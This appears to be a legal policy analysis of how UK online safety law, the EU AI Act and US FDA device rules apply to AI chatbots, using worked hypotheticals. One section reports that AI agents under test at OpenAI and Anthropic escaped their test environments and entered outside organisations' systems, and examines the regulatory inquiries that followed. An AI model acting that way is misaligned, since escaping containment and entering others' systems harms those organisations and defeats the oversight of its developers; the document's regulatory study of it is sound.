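The Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A user-to-user service is one where users may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a sharing function, even if nobody uses it, so a "share this chat" button can turn a chatbot into a user-to-user service.

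A search service is one that includes a search engine, and the British definition is looser than the European one. Under the Act's *Interpretation and final provisions*, searching "some websites or databases" is enough, and only a service that searches just one is excluded. A shop's chatbot that looks things up on the shop's own site is therefore not a search service, but a travel chatbot that checks several airlines' sites probably is. Under the same provisions, a service does not "include" a search engine that somebody else controls. A small chatbot company that rents its search function from a larger one might therefore argue that its chatbot is not a search service, although Ofcom could answer that the chatbot itself enables the person to search.

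A standalone chatbot can fall outside all three classes. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not regulate a chatbot that does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. This matters more as chatbots spread. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), two thirds of adults also use them, and some people in both groups do so for companionship.

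The 2023 Act does address machine-made content, in its provisions about bots and automated tools. But Parliament had in mind bots on services where users see each other's posts, not a chatbot that is the only other party to the conversation.

### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. People can use it through an account on the social network X or as a separate service. Around the start of 2026, people were using the X account to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, so it had duties to assess the risk of such images, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering them, and remove them swiftly.

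The standalone service could make the same kind of picture, but Ofcom (2026) announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Act generally covers a picture that a chatbot makes without searching the internet only if the picture is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. This holds even if the chatbot searches the web to answer other questions, because the picture is still not a search result. Britain therefore has its own problem with hybrid services, since the Act can cover a chatbot while leaving out much of what it produces.

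Ofcom could still apply the rules on pornography, and it was examining whether xAI used proper age checks. It has used the same rules against Novi, a company that runs AI companions, as GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes. But the duty to check ages is meant to keep children away from pornography, and it does not protect a woman when a stranger uses the chatbot to undress her in a photograph.

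Criminal law changed faster than regulation. On 6 February it became an offence to create such an image of someone without their consent, or to request one. A user who asked standalone Grok for one would be committing a crime, but xAI had no duty under the Online Safety Act to stop them. Other laws did apply, and the data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

Ofcom's investigation of X has been slow. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that accounts without age verification could, in certain circumstances, access pornography on X. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. The case was still open, and Ofcom had not yet found that X broke the law.

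### The new power and the consultation

Parliament responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act 2023, allowing a minister to amend the 2023 Act through regulations approved by Parliament, without a new statute. The regulations must aim to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes listed in the 2023 Act. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, whatever share of its content is AI-generated. Under such regulations, a chatbot's duties would no longer depend on whether it offers search or lets users share content.

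Ministers can require AI services to meet the existing duties on illegal content or similar ones, including risk assessment, safety measures and complaints procedures. They can also add duties to deal with fraudulent advertisements and report child sexual abuse material. They can exempt particular kinds of service but cannot change the Act's definition of harm.

The government opened a consultation on how to use the power on 8 December 2026. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport concedes that under current law "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place". The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also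 lists code generators and some companion bots. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the plan is to create a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and ministers have already decided to close the gap and are asking how to do so.

Each provider would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal material, and then reduce that risk. Companies that fail to do so could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and the government intends to lay regulations before Parliament later that year, so standalone chatbots will stay outside the Act for some time.

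The power covers only illegal content, which may exclude some of the most worrying conversations. The government's examples of illegal content include material that encourages suicide. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* gives almost the same example of content that is dangerous but legal. Both can be right, because encouraging suicide is a crime in England only if the person intends to encourage it. When a bot produces the words, the relevant state of mind under the 2023 Act is that of whoever controls the bot, and a chatbot company hardly ever intends to encourage suicide. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that a service does not have to act on output that falls outside the definition of illegal content. American plaintiffs face a similar difficulty in proving actual malice. Ministers can amend the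 Act's provisions on bots, so they could address the problem, but only if they draft the regulations to cover it.

### Two chatbots with the same risk

Suppose a company sells two companion chatbots, Alder and Birch, built on the same model. Alder can search the web and has a button for sharing a conversation with other users. Birch has neither feature. Neither chatbot can produce pornography. A fifteen-year-old boy talks to one of them every night for two months about wanting to die. He never asks it to search and never shares anything. The chatbot gradually stops urging him to get help.

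| | Alder (search and sharing) | Birch (neither) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, now | Illegal-content and child safety duties, though perhaps not for his conversations | No duties |
| UK, if ministers use the new power | Illegal-content duties extend to whatever the model generates | Illegal-content duties only |
| EU, below 45 million users | Ordinary duties of a search engine | No search-engine duties |
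| EU, above 45 million users | Systemic-risk duties; his conversations are disputed | No search-engine duties |

In Britain today, Alder's share button makes the company subject to the Act, but that may not help the boy. Ofcom's February update describes regulated images in one place as those users "can" share, but a footnote limits regulated content to what users have shared with each other or encountered through search results. Under the footnote's definition, his conversations on Alder would be unregulated, as they would be on Birch.

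The new power would narrow the difference but not remove it. The 2023 Act deals with content that is legal but harmful to children in separate sections, which section 216A does not list among the duties that ministers can extend. A second statute from the same month, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, might partly fill this gap. Its part on *Online safety etc* lets ministers make companies restrict children's access to particular services or functions because of a risk of harm, whether or not anything illegal is involved. The government could use it to stop the boy from using Birch at night. But the company would still not have to find out how its model responds to a suicidal teenager, because the rule would cover only access.

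The European result depends on how many users a service has. A threshold of 45 million makes sense for risks to elections, which grow with the audience, but the danger to the boy is the same whether the app has fifty million users or fifty thousand. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, has its own rules for both products.

Under both systems, the company could reduce its duties by removing features from Alder. Without the share button, illegal material would have one fewer way to spread. But removing web search would mostly make the chatbot worse, because it could no longer look up recent facts or current helpline numbers.

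### Duties written for content that spreads

Much of the detailed practice under these laws concerns posts. In November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid changes to Ofcom's codes of practice before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) describes measures that include hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known illegal material so that a service can remove it before it spreads. Under other measures, services would detect previously unidentified abuse images, ban the users who share them, and keep illegal content out of children's recommended feeds.

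These measures suit a social network, but few of them would help the boy. A sentence the model has just written has no earlier copy in a database. It reaches its whole audience the moment it appears, so taking it down afterwards achieves little. A reporting button works only if he complains about something he has come to rely on. The harm may also come from how the conversation drifts over two months, even if a moderator would call no single message illegal. The government accepts part of this in its announcement, noting that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for parents and regulators to see.

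The underlying duties fit chatbots better than the codes do. A company that must assess the risks of its service can test how the model behaves after weeks of conversation, limit the length of sessions or pass a user in danger to a human. The DSA's references to minors and mental well-being don't depend on content spreading either. But a regulator may not require measures that the law doesn't mention. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the British approach, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown and age checks, which the Act specifically mentioned (*The Online Safety Act*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). If she is right, regulations that merely extend the illegal-content duties to chatbots will probably produce more takedown systems.

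Monitoring long conversations for harm also intrudes on privacy in a way that scanning public posts does not, because software has to read what people say in confidence. OpenAI already did this with Adam Raine's messages, according to his parents' lawsuit.

### Whether the laws have adapted well

There is a good case that existing laws have coped with chatbots. The EU needed no new statute to designate a product that did not exist when it adopted the DSA, and Vermeulen and Lemoine take the designation as confirmation that the Act is technologically neutral. In Britain, the existing duties had not yet taken effect when Ofcom told companies in a 2024 open letter that they applied to generative AI on user-to-user and search services. When the Grok affair exposed a gap in the law, Parliament passed a power to close it within four months, whereas Victorian motorists waited about fifteen years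 after the tricycle case for the law to change.

Sir Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister when the government drew up its plans, defended the design before the same Lords committee. He argued that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost immediately, whereas a general duty of care can cover new harms. He admitted feeling a parent's responsibility for the Act, but blamed Ofcom for using less of its power than the law allows. The committee's chair had just cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child safety duties began. That finding is some evidence against the regime, though Wright replied that the harms are multiplying.

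His argument is sound about what the duties require, but it does not help determine which services they apply to. Parliament wrote a flexible duty and imposed it only on services with particular features, so Ofcom could not have applied it to illegal images generated by standalone Grok, however broadly it interpreted its powers. The proposed category of AI services, by contrast, is too broad. A service "capable" of generating AI content could be a companion app, a translation tool or a bank's help desk, so ministers will have to use exemptions to decide which of these the new duties cover.

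## Product placed on the market: what the EU's AI Act took from product safety law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and models themselves, whereas the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act regulate services. Its drafters took much of its structure from the rules for toys, lifts and machines. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), laws in South Korea and Vietnam also treat AI as a product. Such rules work well when the maker knows what a product is for and the danger to the public begins when the product leaves the factory, but a large AI model may meet neither condition.

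### How the EU regulates a toy

EU product law puts most of its duties on the manufacturer, the firm that makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A company that makes a wooden train must first decide the train's intended purpose. A toy for two-year-olds must have no parts small enough to choke on, whereas a detailed scale model for adult collectors does not count as a toy. The law sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies fill in the details, such as how hard a tester should pull on a wheel. If the company follows a standard, the authorities presume that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers.

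The company then carries out a conformity assessment, which means testing the toy against the requirements and documenting the results. It can do this itself if standards cover all the relevant risks. Otherwise an independent body must examine a sample. The company signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark before placing the train on the EU market, but a prototype in the workshop doesn't need the mark.

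A machine that a factory builds for its own use never reaches a market, so product law also applies when the machine is first used, which is called "putting into service".

### Provider, deployer and high-risk purposes

The AI Act gives the manufacturer's role to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system then needs a conformity assessment, a declaration and a CE mark, as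 the train did. The provider of a recruitment tool does the conformity assessment itself.

The AI Act also gives duties to the deployer, who uses the system at work. Toy law has no equivalent, because the users of toys are children, who have no duties under it. An employer that uses a high-risk recruitment tool, for example, must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool and tell applicants about it.

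The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the product safety model fits fundamental rights least well. A laboratory can measure the force at which a wheel comes off, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether a ranking of job applicants is fair, and people disagree about what a fair ranking would be.

Another criticism is that the Act concentrates duties at market entry and does too little to address general-purpose AI and AI that companies supply as a continuing service. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this criticism in 2022, and *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) repeats it. But the institute was commenting on a draft, and lawmakers greatly changed the treatment of general-purpose AI before passing the Act.

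### Models without an intended purpose

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by intended purpose and had no chapter on general-purpose models. These models fit that scheme badly. The same model can write code, offer medical advice or generate images, as Teichmann points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. A developer could truthfully say that it intended no particular high-risk use, and all the duties would then fall on the firms that built products with the model.

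Governments at first accepted that result. Under a late 2021 draft in the Council, which represents the member states, supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A year later, days after ChatGPT appeared, the Council agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to such systems. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, preferring codes of conduct, and in December the negotiators settled on a separate chapter for these models.

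That chapter sets two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

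The Act presumes that a model belongs to the upper level if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its reach in the EU market. It could use this power to cover a small but capable model like o1-mini, but it would have to notice the model first.

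### A small firm adapts a large model

Suppose a nine-person firm in Ghent wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants. It downloads a large model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and trains it further on 100,000 old applications. Does the firm become the provider of a general-purpose model, with the duties of a frontier laboratory?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set another computing threshold for this. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the firm in Ghent that would be 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes. If the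 model has 100 billion parameters and each application is 1,000 tokens long, the firm has used about 6 × 10^19 operations, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold. If a firm can't find out how much computing went into the original, it uses a third of the relevant threshold in the guidelines instead.

Even a firm that crossed the line would have duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. The firm would not have to document how somebody else trained the original model.

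The one-third rule spares small firms duties they could not meet, but it measures the computing used to modify a model rather than the effect on the model's risks. A short, cheap round of extra training can change those risks a great deal by removing the model's refusals of dangerous requests, yet it will almost never use a third of the original computing.

The firm in Ghent is still the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it sells a recruitment tool under its own name. It must do the conformity assessment and all the work leading up to it. It can examine the 100,000 applications for bias, but not the trillions of words from which the original model learned. The model's developer must give it documentation of the model's abilities and limits. This helps, but a description of the training data is much less useful for finding bias than the data itself.

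Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that buys the Ghent tool and relabels it therefore takes over the provider's duties.

The rule on changes of purpose has odder results. Suppose a personnel manager pastes 300 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot's maker sold it as a general assistant, so on the wording of Article 25 her employer has arguably changed its purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, which the employer has no means of testing properly. The maker must cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough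 to do that.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that the split between provider and deployer breaks down altogether for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. They describe a deployer who takes a freely available model, runs it in a continuous loop and gives it access to a live database. In their view, the Act does not clearly assign responsibility for the result. Article 25 does assign responsibility if the agent ranks job applicants. If the agent pays invoices, however, its purpose is probably not on the high-risk list, in which case nobody has the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

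They also argue that a developer cannot foresee an agent's individual steps, so a rule based on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse cannot work. That goes too far, because a developer can foresee a good deal from an agent's instructions and tools, which they say elsewhere in the paper strictly limit what it can do.

### Duties in force in December 2026

Most of the Ghent firm's duties have not started. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws. The delay was partly due to the product model, which relies on technical standards to define "adequate" accuracy or oversight, because the standards bodies had not finished writing them.

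| Duties | Apply from | What the omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent, from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Left the dates alone |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Gave existing generators until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |
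| High-risk uses on the list, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Delayed them from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Delayed them from 2 August 2027 |

The firm also benefits from the market trigger. If it starts selling the tool before December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply unless it later changes the design significantly. A competitor that starts selling an identical tool a month after the deadline will need to do the full assessment. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both tools.

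For large developers, the most important part of the Act is now its duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their supply and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Exemptions for research and testing

Because the AI Act applies from market entry, it has to specify how it treats what happens before then. It does this through two exemptions. Both are deliberate, since the preamble states that the law should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

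The testing exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It corresponds to the prototype in the toy workshop. The science exemption, in Article 2(6), still applies once a system is in use, but only if the developer built it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes it from product development. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo suggests that, by this standard, training a model with a hidden flaw so that researchers can study the flaw would be scientific research, while work on making training run faster would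 be product development.

The comparison has limits. Pistillo concedes that some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, so scale is a poor test of whether research is pure science. Purpose is not much better, because a laboratory may publish a general finding about neural networks and also use it in its next product.

### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies use many of their models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. If such a model helps to write the company's code or train its successor, it is plainly more than a prototype, but it is an open question whether the Act applies to it.

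The case for coverage begins with AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that lets people use it. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding agent seems to have done that. Under recital 97 of the preamble, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive route, because an internal model is of little use until the company builds it into a system.

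Pistillo also finds the opposite reading anomalous because, if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a company's narrow, weaker tools but not its most capable ones.

The case against counting internal use as placing on the market starts from the wording of Article 2. It covers providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it includes only placing on the market. The drafters could have added the other trigger and did not. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Few people would say that a company has placed something on the market by letting its own employees use it. If internal use were enough, as Pistillo admits, the two triggers would mean almost the same thing.

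Recital 97 also supports this side. It says the duties for a model do not apply if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes from this that the Act generally does not cover internal use. But the two conditions are demanding. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products is hard to call inessential to them. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing on the market.

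Neither side can rely on recital 97 alone, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let them override the articles. The guidelines don't bind the courts either. The case for covering regular internal use seems better, since it gives effect to more of the text. Even then, a model that only staff in San Francisco use could fall outside the Act, because the triggers refer to use in the EU or on its market. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly mentions internal use.

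### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and gained access to the systems of outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

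In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far it has not charged either company with breaking the Act.

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies rely on its exemption for "any" testing before release, because the agents were being tested. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

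The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. The agents reached real systems, but an accident during a laboratory test does not fit that definition.

The Commission takes a broader view of when the duties begin. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The text gives this position some support, since at least one duty can begin well before anyone supplies the model. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the computing threshold,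 and it can know this before training ends.

But a duty that covers a model's whole life applies only to models within the Act. If the company later releases the model, the Commission can say that the duties applied from its training onward, but if the company keeps it as a research project, they may never have applied. The company might therefore learn only months after a test whether it had a duty when it ran the test, so the rule can hardly make people careful during testing, as it is meant to.

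The Commission has better arguments if the facts support them. One is that an unreleased version built on a model already on sale may be covered. Under the guidelines, as Orrick explains, later development by the original provider is part of the same model's life and does not create a new model. Another is that the exemption covers testing "prior to" release or service, so it would not protect tests of a model the company had already released, and perhaps not tests of one its staff in Europe were already using.

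OpenAI's case could depend on that last point. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to the company's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026). If OpenAI used the model solely for research, it can invoke the exclusions. If the model also did ordinary work for the company in the EU, the argument about internal use matters.

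The duty to report is also in dispute. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that enters another company's network and does little damage may cause none of these, even if the event shows that the model has alarming capabilities. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May. If so, the Commission already reads the reporting duty as covering at least some tests.

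The companies can't refuse to answer while lawyers argue. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine. The Commission's strongest remedies are restriction, withdrawal and recall, which come from product law. They suit a faulty toy in the shops, but the Commission cannot recall a model that never left the company. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He would prefer regulators to specify safeguards, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

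The same trigger applies in EU liability law when an outsider is injured. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, while American courts are still deciding case by case whether it is one. But a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Gori notes that the manufacturer can also argue that it lost control of the product against its will. He questions whether that should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company whose systems an agent had entered would have to sue under ordinary national law.

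## Medical device: when health advice from software needs approval

Toymakers can usually certify their own products, but makers of riskier medical devices need a regulator's permission before selling them. "Medical device" is therefore one of the most burdensome legal categories for an AI company. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on what the company says it is for.

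### Intended use

American law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, treating or preventing disease. *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes this definition and lists the main duties that follow from it. Device makers must register with the agency, label their products properly, run a quality system and report injuries. Many also need FDA review before they start selling. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review. For the middle class, the maker usually has to show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. Devices in the highest class need full approval.

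Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. A desk lamp becomes a device if it is sold to treat winter depression. The FDA judges intent from evidence such as labels, advertisements, statements by sales staff and the product's design. A company therefore can't avoid the device rules by printing "not for medical use" on software it advertises as a way to find out what is wrong with you.

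### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion is for general wellness: software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. Another is for clinical decision support, which helps clinicians decide what to do. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software escapes device law only if it meets all four of these criteria:

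1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

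The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a program that assesses a mole in a holiday photo fails the first criterion.

The third criterion leaves out patients. The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device.

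A language model will probably have most trouble meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends telling the clinician in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, what data it used and how the logic applied to this patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition because the doctor can't tell what information it used from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her or which variables mattered most. A chatbot can write a fluent justification for any recommendation, but that text may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation. The developer could answer that the doctor can review the basis by opening the cited guideline and checking it, and the FDA does accept alternative approaches.

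The government can also bring a particular software function back under device law if it finds, after notice and public comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on both exclusions. Guidance does not bind the agency or the courts, but companies can learn from it when the FDA expects to act.

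The FDA's 2022 guidance treated decision support software as a device if it gave the doctor one answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that this was hard to apply when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements in that situation, as long as the software meets the other criteria. But *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency still thinks such software fails the third criterion and is only choosing not to regulate it, so it can change its mind later.

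A program no longer needs FDA review to predict a patient's future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does need authorisation if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA's guidance does not show where between these two cases the requirement begins.

Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, but the FDA now treats urgency mainly as a problem under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis for a recommendation.

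The wellness guidance changed more. The FDA had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable estimates blood pressure, arguing that such a measurement was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive wearable can report blood pressure as a wellness feature if the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the clarity but ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

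Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented both documents as AI policy, yet neither is specifically about AI. Covington adds that the decision support guidance contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers for consumers.

### One answer about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had chest pressure for forty minutes, with sweating and pain down his left arm. Three companies sell products built on the same AI model. Given this description, all three products return exactly the same answer, that he may be having a heart attack and should get emergency care now.

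The first company sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals, where a triage nurse types in the symptoms. The tool reads only text, so it meets the first two criteria. It fails the other two because it gives a specific diagnosis in an emergency. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses written heart-trace reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The new leniency for single recommendations applies only to software that meets the remaining criteria, so this company needs the FDA's permission.

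The second company sells a wellness app that promotes exercise and sleep for a healthy heart. The wellness policy covers those claims but not the answer about chest pain, because that answer names a disease and urges specific medical action. When a reading is out of range, the guidance lets a wellness product suggest that seeing a professional may be helpful, as long as the product does not name a condition or call the reading abnormal. The FDA wrote the guidance with sensors in mind, so it is unclear how the agency would apply it to typed symptoms. If the company followed the guidance anyway, the man would get a vaguer and more dangerous answer.

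The third company runs a general-purpose chatbot and states in its terms that the service is not for diagnosis. Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. This product is the most likely to reach the man at home, with no nurse present, but the company has none of the duties of a device maker.

When a company adds medical features to a chatbot, it is harder to claim that the chatbot has no medical purpose. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, while stating that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, which would make it an unregulated medical device. Their case is reasonable, because the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design despite a disclaimer. They also think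 the FDA should be obliged to intervene, but that would require a change in the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

### Instructing a model to stay within the exclusion

Telling a model to follow the four criteria may not keep it outside device law. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on simulated clinical scenarios. Both readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates, despite instructions to stay within its guidance. They did so most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. This is unsurprising, because the most useful answer in an emergency is usually a single clear instruction,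 which the criteria rule out.

The 2024 preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* described this output as "in violation of FDA's requirements". The abstract of the journal version drops that phrase and concludes that regulation is needed if such models are formally deployed for clinical use. The later wording is more accurate because a model's output alone does not show what its maker intended.

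The experiment is good evidence that a written instruction did not reliably keep the output of 2024 models within a legal category. Newer models may well follow such instructions better. But the researchers tested whether the output resembled a device's, not whether it was good advice. A model that followed the instruction perfectly might still give the man with chest pain bad advice, such as a list of possible causes for his doctor to consider.

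### Chatbots for mental health

The boundary between wellness and treatment is especially thin in mental health. The FDA's wellness guidance covers a claim to manage stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. The maker of an app that tracks sleep and exercise may even mention anxiety, if it says only that a healthy routine "may help living well with" the condition. A chatbot could have the same conversation about panic attacks whichever of these claims its maker chose.

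In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts called for a clearer framework for telling devices from wellness products, and for the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription devices with clinical oversight. According to MedTech Dive, William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health.

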